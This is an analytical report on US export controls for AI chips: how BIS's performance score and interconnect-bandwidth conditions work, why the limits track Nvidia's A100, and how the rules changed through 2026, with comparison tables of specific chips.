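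As a measure of AI performance, the rule overrates long formats. A chip that runs at 75 teraFLOPS at 64 bits, and has no faster mode, scores 4,800, the same as a chip that runs at 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, but has only a quarter of its AI speed. However, BIS also wanted to keep China from using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the simulations used in that work often need the extra digits. A single scale that covers both uses will be somewhat inaccurate for each.

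There is a good argument for giving operations on shorter numbers some discount. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, describes the rapid growth of GPU speed for AI, but people who cite it compare older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, this comparison gives an estimate of progress nearly double the study's own, although the shorter formats can do less. Shortening numbers also cannot continue for long, because a number must have at least one bit. These points do not show that the discount should be exactly proportional to length.

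### Chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic

The A100 could already process 4-bit integers in 2020, but Nvidia's Tensor Cores did not support 4-bit or 6-bit floating-point numbers until the Blackwell generation in 2024. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the new formats give each small block of neighboring numbers a shared scale factor that lets the block represent large or small quantities.

On the first Blackwell chips, speed multiplied by bit length was the same at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Nvidia advertised dense speeds of up to about 2,500 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, 5,000 at 8 bits and 10,000 at 4 bits, each of which gives a score of 40,000. With Blackwell Ultra in 2025, the company raised the 4-bit speed to about 15,000 teraFLOPS and left the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds unchanged. This raised the 4-bit score to 60,000. Exporters must use the highest score, so the chip's official score rose by half.

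Chip designers therefore decide whether a chip's score stays the same across number formats. Nvidia kept it constant for the A100 but partly abandoned that approach five years later. The score can also change with 6-bit numbers. It is 50 percent higher than the 4-bit score if the chip processes 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones, and 25 percent lower than the 8-bit score if it processes them only as fast as 8-bit ones.

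Newer number formats have made bit length harder to state. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number effectively takes up 4.5 bits. Using 4.5 instead of 4 would raise the score by an eighth. BIS defined bit length in 2022 and again in 2023, before GPUs supported such formats, and neither definition covers how to count a shared scale factor.

Blackwell Ultra exceeds 4,800 many times over in any of the three formats, so these details make no difference for a chip that fast. They matter for a chip designed to stay just under the limit, which can do almost 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and almost 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. If developers learn to do the same work with 4-bit numbers, the same limit allows four times as many useful multiplications as it did at 16 bits. This is the most serious weakness of the linear weight, because AI developers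 have been moving toward shorter formats for years.

### The case for a simple rule

BIS had learned from CTP that a complicated formula is hard to apply. By the end of CTP's use, exporters sometimes needed proprietary details of a computer's design to calculate it, and even then experts had difficulty agreeing on the result. According to the bureau's 2006 practitioner's guide, a rating for export control should be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and it should produce a single number. Bits × TOPS meets these requirements about as well as any measure could. The definitions of "operation" and "bit length" in the 2022 text caused exporters trouble, not the multiplication.

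More accurate weights would also have problems. BIS could base them on circuit area, for example by squaring the number of leading digits. But bfloat16, which has 8 such digits, would then score about half as much as half precision, which has 11, although the A100 runs both at the same speed and developers use both for training. Weights based on benchmarks would depend on software, which improves after the chip is made. Before 2006, people inside and outside the government suggested adding memory speed or link speed to the formula, but BIS found that every such alternative raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

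A linear weight gives every format some credit, including formats not yet invented. BIS could also have set a separate limit for each format it judged important for AI, but it would have risked leaving out formats that became important later. This had happened with APP. In 2006, BIS decided, with good reasons and the agreement of its technical advisers, that short formats did not matter, and APP consequently gave some of the most important chips of the following decade a rating of zero. When BIS rewrote the calculation in 2023, it worked with the same advisory committee that had developed APP, and it kept the linear weight.

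BIS could have made a modest correction within the same framework by treating every format shorter than 8 bits as 8 bits long. The limit for 4-bit arithmetic would then have been 600 TOPS instead of 1,200. This change would have penalized chips like the A100, whose score would have risen to 39,936 (4,992 × 8) because of its one-bit mode, and any weaker chip whose maker had included very short formats that customers rarely used.

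## The 600-gigabyte-per-second condition on traffic between chips

Under the 2022 text of 3A090, a chip could score far above 4,800 and still need no license under that entry if it exchanged data slowly enough with other chips. BIS put the transfer-rate condition at the start of the entry, followed by "and any of the following" and the four scoring paragraphs, so the entry covered a chip only if it met the transfer-rate condition and at least one of those four paragraphs.

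### The wording

The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the limit to a chip's "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs", so an exporter must add up the rates of every connection, whatever technology it uses. A chip with three kinds of links, each running at 250 gigabytes per second, has a total rate of 750 and exceeds the 600 limit, even though each link is well below it.

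"Bidirectional" means the data a chip sends and the data it receives both count. Network engineers usually quote speeds in one direction, in bits per second. A 200-gigabit network port can send 25 gigabytes per second and receive another 25 at the same time, so it adds 50 to the total.

The condition applies to chips that "have or are programmable to have" such a rate. This matters most for programmable logic, whose connections depend on how the customer configures the chip. If such a chip has 100 ports that can each carry 3 gigabytes per second each way, its rate is 600 gigabytes per second, even if the customer plans to use only 40 ports. The same words should cover a chip whose maker has slowed the links with a software setting that a customer could reverse. BIS did not explain how permanent a reduction had to be, but a maker that physically disables some of the links has a much better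 argument that its chip falls below the threshold.

BIS counted only traffic "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories", which leaves out a chip's main memory. Without this exclusion, most powerful graphics cards for home computers would also have passed 600 gigabytes per second on memory traffic alone, and the condition would have been almost useless for telling chips apart. Transfers to a flash chip do count, because flash storage keeps its contents without power, but they are usually small. If one GPU reads data from another's memory, that traffic also counts because it passes through the second GPU.

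### Adding up the A100's links

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists two connections that count toward the 600 gigabytes per second, NVLink and PCI Express. PCI Express is the standard connection between a computer's main processor and its add-on cards.

| Connection on the A100 | Each way (GB/s) | Both ways (GB/s) | Counts toward the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, 12 links | 300 | 600 | yes |
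| PCI Express, fourth generation | 32 | 64 | yes |
| Total of the two | 332 | 664 | |
| Main memory, depending on version | | 1,555 to 2,039 | no |

With PCI Express included, the A100 exceeds the limit by about 11 percent. If BIS had counted traffic in only one direction, the chip's rate would have been 332 gigabytes per second, and it would have needed no license under 3A090.

The measure does not depend on how many other chips the links reach. Nvidia sells the A100 in two forms. One sits on a server board, where switch chips let up to 16 GPUs exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second. The other is a plug-in card, which a small bridge can connect to only one other card at the same speed. Both have the same transfer rate under the rule, although only the first is suited to splitting a model among many GPUs.

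### What each condition leaves out

A limit on transfer rate alone would also have covered switch chips, which pass data between other chips without doing matrix arithmetic. In Nvidia's DGX A100 server, six switch chips connect eight GPUs and together carry 4.8 terabytes per second. Each carries 800 gigabytes per second, well above the 600-gigabyte limit, but on any sensible count of operations it scores far below the rule's other threshold of 4,800.

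A limit on arithmetic alone would have covered fast graphics chips that work by themselves. Such a chip has about a tenth of the transfer rate in 3A090 if its only connection is fourth-generation PCI Express, so the entry does not cover it, however high its arithmetic score.

At the October 2022 briefing, Kendler described the covered chips as very fast ones that can also send information to other chips "very rapidly". She said that BIS had limited the measures to the items of greatest security concern to disrupt commerce as little as possible. She did not explain why fast links should distinguish the chips of greatest concern.

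Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's analysis that month that the White House was trying to limit the controls to chips designed for the data centers and supercomputing facilities that train and run large AI models, and to still let China buy chips for individual machines such as game consoles. By this reasoning, the transfer rate is evidence of what a chip is for. Fast links take up space on the chip and need expensive boards and switches, and a game console has no other GPU to exchange data with, so a designer would include them only for customers who connect many chips.

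That was a sound inference about the chips on sale in 2022, but a chip may not need 600 gigabytes per second to be useful for training. The speed it needs depends heavily on how developers divide the work among chips.

### Eight chips with a copy of the model each

A server with eight chips might train a model with 10 billion parameters. In the simplest arrangement, each chip has its own copy of the model, and the chips average their gradients, or corrections, at the end of every step. At two bytes (16 bits) per gradient, one full set takes up 20 gigabytes.

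A common method is to arrange the chips in a ring and divide the gradients into eight parts of 2.5 gigabytes. Each chip sends one part to its neighbor, which adds its own values and sends the sum on. After seven rounds, each chip has the complete total for one part. The chips then pass these totals around the ring for another seven rounds, until all of them have every part. Each chip has sent 14 parts by the end:

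14 × 2.5 GB = 35 GB.

The chip receives as much data as it sends during the exchange. Sending 35 gigabytes takes 35 / 300 = 0.117 seconds at 300 gigabytes per second, the NVLink speed of the A100 in one direction. The exchange takes 0.175 seconds at 200 gigabytes per second each way, the speed of the A800 that Nvidia later made for China.

Whether the extra 0.058 seconds matter depends on how long the chips spend calculating. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of the six belong to the forward pass and four to the backward pass, which produces the gradients. If each chip handles 16,384 tokens per step, it has to perform

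6 × 10 billion × 16,384 ≈ 983 trillion operations.

An A100 would need about 3.15 seconds for that at its peak 16-bit speed. With the exchange added, a step takes 3.27 seconds on the faster links and 3.33 seconds on the slower ones. Cutting the link speed by a third therefore makes training less than 2 percent slower.

The real loss can be even smaller, because a chip calculates the gradients of the last layer first and can send them while it works backward through the rest of the model. The backward pass takes about 2.1 seconds here, so either exchange can easily overlap with it. In principle, even PCI Express, at 32 gigabytes per second, would be fast enough, since the exchange would then take 1.1 seconds.

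The speed of the links matters more when a developer spreads a fixed amount of text over more chips to finish sooner, because each chip has less text to process but the gradients still take up 20 gigabytes. With 2,048 tokens per chip, the calculation takes 0.39 seconds, and the slower links would lengthen the step by 11 percent if the chip could not send and calculate at the same time.

The full set of data would not fit on one A100, which has at most 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights and gradients take up 40 gigabytes, and the usual training methods also keep about 12 bytes of records per parameter, which adds 120 gigabytes. Developers can divide those records among the eight chips. Each chip then updates an eighth of the weights and sends the new weights around the ring in place of the summed gradients, so the traffic is still 35 gigabytes.

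### Eight chips that share every layer

A complete copy of a larger model does not fit on each chip, so developers also split individual layers. Each of the eight chips then stores an eighth of every layer, and all eight work on the same text. They have to add up their partial sums before continuing, as in the earlier example with two chips.

A language model with 32 layers that represents each token by 5,120 numbers has about 10 billion parameters. In a common way of splitting such a model, the chips combine their partial sums twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, which makes 128 exchanges per step. To keep the amount of arithmetic per chip the same as before, let the eight chips together process 8 × 16,384 = 131,072 tokens. Each exchange then involves

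131,072 × 5,120 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 GB.

With the ring method, each chip sends 1.75 times this amount, or 2.35 gigabytes. Over 128 exchanges, it sends about 301 gigabytes, nearly nine times the traffic of the first arrangement. The table compares the two arrangements, with 3.15 seconds of calculation in each case and no overlap between sending and calculating.

| Speed each way | Exchange time, full copies | Exchange time, split layers | Whole step, full copies | Whole step, split layers |
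|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 GB/s | 0.12 s | 1.0 s | 3.3 s | 4.2 s |
| 200 GB/s | 0.18 s | 1.5 s | 3.3 s | 4.7 s |
| 32 GB/s | 1.1 s | 9.4 s | 4.2 s | 12.5 s |

Splitting layers makes training much more sensitive to link speed, partly because of the volume of traffic. The next calculation also needs the result of the exchange, so the chips are mostly idle while they wait. Processing more text per step would make the exchange a smaller part of the step if the chips held full copies of the model, but it does not help when layers are split, because every additional token adds traffic as well as arithmetic.

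Allen's reasoning holds up well at the bottom of the table. Eight chips connected only by PCI Express would take three times as long per step as eight A100s, so few developers would want to split layers across them. But the drop from 300 to 200 gigabytes per second causes a loss of only 12 percent, assuming the chips calculate at peak speed. At half that speed, which is more realistic, the calculation takes twice as long and the loss falls to about 7 percent.

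Developers can also adapt to slower links by splitting the model by depth, so that each chip handles four consecutive layers. A chip then passes on only the output of its last layer and, in the backward pass, the corresponding gradients. In the example, that is about 2.7 gigabytes per step instead of 301. The later chips are idle until the first results reach them, but developers can reduce this idle time by feeding the text through in small portions.

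The condition is also a poor guide to how well a chip works in a very large cluster. NVLink accounts for 600 of the A100's 664 gigabytes per second, but on this generation of servers it connects at most 16 GPUs. Traffic to the rest of the cluster goes through network cards, which are attached by PCI Express and much slower. A maker could slow down NVLink to bring the chip's total below 600 without affecting that traffic.

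The total rate may hardly matter for inference when the chips serve one user at a time. A model whose layers are split across chips then produces one token at a time, and each exchange involves only 5,120 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes. At 300 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes well under a microsecond, far less than the fixed delay in starting an exchange, which is typically several microseconds. The total rate becomes important again when the chips serve many users at once or read long documents.

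A limit of 600 gigabytes per second therefore separated chips by their intended use, but chips just below it were still practical for training. Because the rule controlled only chips that met both conditions, a maker could keep a chip's computing speed, slow its links somewhat and sell a product that lost little of its value for training. Nvidia did this within weeks of the rule.

### The missing definition

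BIS explained the arithmetic score in several technical notes, but its only instruction for the transfer rate was to use the manufacturer's highest claim, as for TOPS. That instruction doesn't settle whether to add the rates of different connections. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists NVLink and PCI Express separately and gives no total, so the highest published figure is 600 gigabytes per second, while the sum over all inputs and outputs is 664. The A100 meets the condition either way. But a version with 11 of the 12 NVLink connections would have had 550 gigabytes per second on NVLink and 614 in total, and an exporter who relied on the highest published figure would have concluded that it needed no license. The sum is the better reading because the rule uses the words "aggregate" and "all inputs and outputs".

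Brochures can also be loosely worded. In a technical article on the A100, Nvidia gives the "per-link data rate" as 50 gigabits per second, but that is the speed of a single pair of wires, and each link has four pairs in each direction. Multiplying 50 gigabits by the 12 links gives 75 gigabytes per second, an eighth of the 600 stated in the same sentence.

A chip's ports may share an internal path that is too slow for all of them to run at full speed together. For arithmetic, BIS specified that all processing elements operate at once, but it gave no such instruction for links. Many processors also consist of several pieces of silicon in one package. The traffic between these pieces, which can be very large, counts if each piece is a separate integrated circuit, but not if the whole package is one circuit. Treating the package as one circuit is the more natural reading, because the export list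 elsewhere treats "multichip" circuits as a kind of integrated circuit, but the 2022 text does not settle the point.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), posted three weeks after the announcement, cover chip factories, the activities of US citizens, licensing and encryption, but not the transfer rate. A public commenter on the rule then asked the bureau for a technical note or formal definition explaining specifically how to calculate the rate over all inputs and outputs.

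The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in October 2023 that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" (an ECCN is an entry's code) and that new technical notes would make the parameter clearer. In the rule published in the same document, however, the revised 3A090 has no transfer-rate condition, and its four technical notes deal with total processing performance, sparsity and performance density. An exporter who read only the reply would have believed that chips with slow links were still exempt.

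BIS most likely wrote the reply for an earlier draft and forgot to change it. It made a similar mistake elsewhere in the rule. In its April 2024 corrections, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), BIS acknowledged that ten list entries referred to a "Note 4 to 3A090", which it had deleted before publication. It also expanded its replies to several public comments, but those replies were in the companion rule on chipmaking equipment. None of the corrections it listed for the chip rule concerned the reply about the transfer rate. BIS corrected 3A090 again in February 2025, but that correction concerned the entry's license requirement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

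The measure survived the 2023 revision only in the lower tier in entry 3A991, where the limit is 150 gigabytes per second. The commenter's question therefore still matters for that tier, and it is now harder to answer. Under the 2022 notes to 3A991, exporters also had to use the manufacturer's highest claim. BIS dropped that instruction in 2023 when it rewrote the notes to match its new way of counting operations, so the entry no longer explains how to calculate the transfer rate.

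## Why the line was drawn at the level of Nvidia's A100

The rule's limits, a performance score of 4,800 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second, closely match the specifications of Nvidia's A100. The A100 scores 4,992, and its NVLink connections carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS did not publish how it derived either limit, but a score of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which looks like the A100's 312 trillion rounded down. The US government had also used the A100 as its reference point in a notice to Nvidia six weeks before the rule.

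### The notices of August 2022

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Nvidia told its investors five days later in a securities filing, which is excerpted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022).

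According to Converge Digest (2022), the notice also covered any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip speed both reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100", and any system that contained such a chip. In October, BIS kept this two-part test but replaced the comparison to the A100 with specific numbers.

Fortune (2022) reported that a similar order required AMD to stop sending its top AI chip, the MI250, to China. The government told Nvidia that the aim was to keep its products from reaching the Chinese and Russian militaries.

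BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which binds only that company. At the October briefing, someone pointed out that the computer manufacturers who build these chips into servers had not received one. Kendler declined to say whether BIS had issued specific letters, and replied that the October rule now governed. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), a law firm's alert from the week of the announcement, also presents the rule as a successor to the August notices. Nvidia could ask the government what "roughly equivalent" meant, but a rule for every exporter needed figures that anyone could check.

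### The reasons for this level

BIS designed the controls to "only apply to the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today", as Kendler put it. The A100 did not fit that description well, because Nvidia had introduced it in 2020 and was about to replace it with the H100, which scores more than three times as high. But the A100 was the fastest Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could already buy in quantity. A limit at the H100's level would have left the A100 on sale and blocked a chip that had barely begun to ship.

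BIS wanted to disturb ordinary trade as little as possible, and a much lower limit would have covered chips bought for graphics, for single machines or for running small models. At the level BIS chose, about $400 million of Nvidia's expected sales for the quarter, or roughly 7 percent of its $5.9 billion revenue forecast, were to Chinese customers and potentially subject to the new requirement.

Basing the limits on an existing product made it immediately clear which sales had to stop. It also left little margin, since an A100 that ran 4 percent slower would have scored below 4,800, and one with slightly slower links would have fallen below the other limit. The limits were based on the market in the autumn of 2022, and chip designers could use them to plan new chips that fell just below.

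BIS also avoided having to define artificial intelligence. The rule sets limits on speed and data transfer, so an exporter only has to read a chip's data sheet. A definition would have required exporters to know what software a customer planned to run, and to decide whether something like a weather model that includes a neural network counts as AI. The same A100 can train a chatbot or simulate a missile, and BIS was worried about both uses.

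### Limiting products instead of screening buyers

BIS could have left the A100 on general sale and refused only customers with military ties. Some comments on the 2022 rule made arguments that favored this approach. One commenter emphasized the benefits of trade with China, including revenue that American companies reinvest in research. Another argued that exporters' sophisticated compliance programs, which screen out sanctioned and military customers, should reduce the need for new controls.

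The Bureau of Industry and Security replied to the first that military-civil fusion had made it much harder to identify transactions that would serve only civilian purposes. It replied to the second that compliance programs are designed to follow the rules as written. This second answer has merit, because a company that checks every customer perfectly will still sell an uncontrolled chip to a buyer with a clean record, and that buyer can later resell the chip or take on military work. Shell companies had already shown how easily this happens by supplying Intel's processors to a Chinese military university.

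A limit on the product also blocks sales to harmless buyers, but a higher threshold blocks fewer of them. BIS also kept some controls on buyers, and the same rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties for which exporters need special licenses. It also restricted goods for Chinese supercomputers, whoever owned them. A chip below both limits in 3A090 could therefore still need a license if it was going to one of these organizations or machines.

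### The lower tier

The lower tier that BIS added to entry 3A991 covers any chip that reaches either 8 trillion operations per second or a data transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second, whereas 3A090 covers only chips that meet both of its conditions. A switch chip that does almost no arithmetic can therefore fall into the lower tier because of its transfer rate alone.

BIS also stated the lower arithmetic limit in plain TOPS, without multiplying by bit length. A chip that performs 8 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers would score 64 under the main measure, one seventy-fifth of 4,800. The data transfer limit is much closer, at a quarter of the one in 3A090.

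Ordinary consumer products exceed 8 TOPS. Apple's A16, a phone chip from September 2022, performs about 17 trillion operations per second in the part that runs neural networks. Such a low limit was workable because the tier required a license for only a few destinations, including Iran, Syria, North Korea and Russia, where the United States already restricted much ordinary technology. If BIS had applied the limit to China, a large share of the phone trade would have needed licenses. BIS still found the tier too strict in places, and in 2023 it made these chips eligible for a license exception for consumer communication devices.

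The two tiers left a very wide range of chips free of any performance-based license requirement for China, from phone processors to accelerators rated just under 4,800. Faster chips were also free of it if their links were slow.

### A fixed limit and a growing lead

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, announced a new aim for export controls, which Kendler restated at the briefing. In technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the United States would try to keep "as large of a lead as possible" rather than just a "relative" advantage over competitors. Sullivan called the earlier policy a "sliding scale", under which the country tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

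A policy of staying a couple of generations ahead requires a limit that rises over time. The limit for whole computers, measured in adjusted peak performance, had risen this way, so foreign buyers could get steadily faster computers as long as these remained some distance behind the best. BIS set it at 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS in 2006. It was 29 when companies commented on the 2022 rule, and they expected it to rise soon to 70. That would be a 93-fold increase in about 17 years, or a doubling every 2.6 years.

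BIS included no schedule for raising the threshold of 4,800. If it stays fixed while American chips improve, the gap between them and the threshold will widen without any further decision by BIS. The table shows this for Nvidia's leading chips, using for each chip a number format that gives its highest dense score.

| Nvidia chip | Year | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Score | Multiple of 4,800 |
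|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 3.3 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 10,000 at 4 bits | 40,000 | 8.3 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 12.5 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 | 29 |

The figure for Rubin is the training speed that Nvidia announced in January 2026. The company also advertised 50,000 teraFLOPS for inference, which would give a score of 200,000, or 42 times the limit. But that speed depends on compressing data during the calculation, so it may not qualify as a dense rate. Some of the growth in the table comes from the move to 4-bit numbers.

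If BIS had raised the 4,800 threshold as quickly as the older limit for computers rose, it would have reached about 14,000 by late 2026, slightly below the H100's score. Chinese companies could then buy chips about three times as fast as the A100 without a license.

Kendler's description of the rule and Sullivan's aim were compatible in October 2022, but they conflict as chips improve. BIS would have to keep raising the limit to cover only the most advanced chips in existence, but leave it unchanged to keep the largest possible lead. By 2026, leaving it unchanged meant controlling a six-year-old product.

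There is a good case for leaving the threshold where it is. An A100 can simulate a hypersonic missile as well in 2026 as it could in 2022, even though faster chips now exist. In the race to build the best AI models, where relative speed matters more, a fixed threshold puts Chinese developers at a greater disadvantage each year. However, the policy's drawbacks also grow as more ordinary products exceed the threshold, and the policy stops working once Chinese buyers can get equally fast chips from other suppliers.

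### Lost sales and foreign suppliers

Several comments on the 2022 rule were about the possibility of foreign products replacing American ones. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule was too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage and intended to keep the controls as focused as possible.

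BIS had a stronger answer to the concern that rivals outside China would take over Nvidia's Chinese customers. A European or Korean designer would also have needed a license to supply them if its factory used American equipment or software covered by the rule. Kendler had also said that officials would consider foreign availability when reviewing license applications, and that BIS would ask partner countries to adopt matching controls.

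One commenter told BIS that China's military relies mainly on older chips made in China and could probably develop more advanced ones if it needed them, though slowly and at considerable cost. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the newest chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. It did not address the prediction that China could develop its own advanced chips.

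BIS came closer in its reply to another commenter, who had observed that the rule was already giving Chinese suppliers of materials a significant boost. BIS acknowledged that Chinese companies might try to fill gaps in the market. It said it had aimed its list entries at "key gateway items" that Chinese buyers needed and nobody manufactured in China. It promised to monitor the situation and asked the public for evidence about Chinese capabilities.

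The case for a limit of 4,800 has weakened since Huawei's Ascend 910C reached Chinese customers in 2025. The chip performs about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of about 12,500. But Huawei could make far fewer accelerators than Nvidia that year, so its chips could not fully replace Nvidia's. The controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, but they also kept a large volume of computing power out of China while Huawei was catching up.

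Another commenter pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to evaluate controls on an ongoing basis so that they do not harm American leadership in technology. Comments on the same topic also included a warning that the United States would struggle to keep a large lead if it alienated its allies and restricted sales of consumer technology. BIS defended Sullivan's aim but did not promise to keep the threshold at 4,800. It agreed to regular reviews and said that technical parameters in particular might need reevaluation over time.

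### Where 4,800 applies in late 2026

Since the 2023 revision, paragraph 3A090.a, the top tier of controlled chips, has covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, however slow its links are. BIS now also controls chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 4,800 if their performance density is high enough.

The requirement remained in place after the government backed away from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a broader rule that would have extended licensing to the whole world. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed licenses for chips going to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig traced this requirement to the 2023 rule and described it as fully in force for chips in 3A090.a and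 the tier below.

In November 2026, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists no change to the performance limits in 3A090. The 4,800 threshold therefore still helps determine whether a chip needs a license, and it now applies to many more destinations than in 2022.

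The threshold no longer determines how officials treat a license application. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. President Trump had announced on December 8, 2025, that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra, 2026).

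In 2026, BIS again appears to have taken its numbers from products. It set the limits just high enough for the MI325X and the H200 to qualify for the easier review, after setting the 2022 limits just low enough to include the A100. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 20,900, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

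To qualify for the easier review, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume the maker has shipped to American customers. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country. Applications to ship the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

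Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in the announcement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (BIS, 2026). The H200 is from the same generation as the H100, one behind Blackwell and two behind Rubin. For chips that officials approve, the policy comes close to the older practice of staying a couple of generations ahead. BIS has kept the fixed limit above which chips need a license and added a second, higher limit that it can raise to allow more sales.

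The government also used a product to set a control threshold in April 2025. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that it needed a license for the H20, a chip it had designed for China, and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. As in August 2022, the government extended the controls through a notice to one company before doing so in any public rule.

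The November 2026 rule uses TPP for a different purpose. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop buyers from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. Chinese companies could rent controlled chips in foreign data centers without importing them, and BIS had long allowed this. It concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

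Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a total of more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other countries in the group. Several sites count as one if they share work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The table lists this limit with the two that apply to single chips.

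| TPP limit | What the exporter measures | Effect | Equivalent in A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | one chip | license required at or above the limit | 0.96 |
| 21,000 | one chip, with a separate memory limit | case-by-case review below the limit | 4.2 |
| 12,000,000 | all chips serving the companies concerned | license required above the limit | about 2,400 |

The largest limit equals 2,500 chips that score 4,800, but only about 760 H200s or 200 Blackwell Ultras. It also requires data centers to find out who owns their customers, which is the kind of screening BIS had tried to avoid in 2022. Data centers may even have to find out what their customers are computing, because BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software online shops use to suggest products.

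## Which data-center and consumer chips fell above or below the line

Very few chips on sale in October 2022 reached both limits in 3A090. Nvidia's A100 and H100 did, as did AMD's MI250 and MI250X. A question sent to Kendler for the October briefing listed the same four chips, which Nvidia and AMD had named as subject to the August notices. The October limits therefore did not change which leading American accelerators needed a license.

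The results were less predictable for other products. Some chips much faster than the A100 needed no license because their links were slow, and a new gaming card scored higher than the A100. In the table below, speeds are for dense operations, scores use the bit length of the numbers a chip multiplies, and transfer rates include PCI Express where the maker publishes that rate. Where several number formats give the same score, the table lists only one.

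| Chip | Best dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Limits reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 664 | both |
| Nvidia H100, server-board version | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 1,028 | both |
| Nvidia H100, plug-in card | 1,513 at 8 bits | 12,104 | 728 | both |
| AMD MI250X | 383 at 16 bits | 6,128 | about 800 | both |
| AMD MI250 | 362 at 16 bits | 5,794 | 600 or more | both |
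| Biren BR100, as first announced | 2,048 at 8 bits | 16,384 | 640 | both |
| Cerebras WSE-2 | about 7,500 at 16 bits | about 120,000 | about 300 | score only |
| Biren BR104 | 1,024 at 8 bits | 8,192 | about 320 | score only |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 661 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 64 | score only |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 4 (network switch) | almost none | near 0 | 6,400 | transfer rate only |
| Google TPU v4 | 275 at 16 bits | 4,400 | 540 to 600 | transfer rate only, or neither |
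| Huawei Ascend 910 | 256 at 16 bits | 4,096 | under 300 | neither |
| Nvidia RTX 4080 (gaming) | 390 at 8 bits | 3,119 | 64 | neither |
| Nvidia L40 | 362 at 8 bits | 2,896 | 64 | neither |
| AMD MI210 | 181 at 16 bits | 2,896 | 364 | neither |
| Nvidia A30 | 330 at 8 bits | 2,640 | 264 | neither |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 (gaming) | 284 at 8 bits | 2,272 | about 177 | neither |
| Baidu Kunlun 2 | 256 at 8 bits | 2,048 | about 200 | neither |
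| Nvidia V100 | 125 at 16 bits | 2,000 | 332 | neither |

### The H100 and Biren's BR100

On its product page for the H100, Nvidia gives the speed for 8-bit floating-point numbers as 3,958 teraFLOPS, with an asterisk. A footnote in a data sheet from Nvidia explains that such figures assume sparsity and that the dense speed is half as high. The score is therefore

(3,958 / 2) × 8 = 15,832.

The 16-bit speed gives the same result, or a slightly lower 15,824 if it is rounded to 989 teraFLOPS. An exporter who overlooked the footnote would get 31,664.

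The H100's NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second, and its fifth-generation PCI Express connection carries 128, for a total of 1,028. In another data sheet, Nvidia (2024) describes the 900 figure as bidirectional, so the exporter doesn't need to double it.

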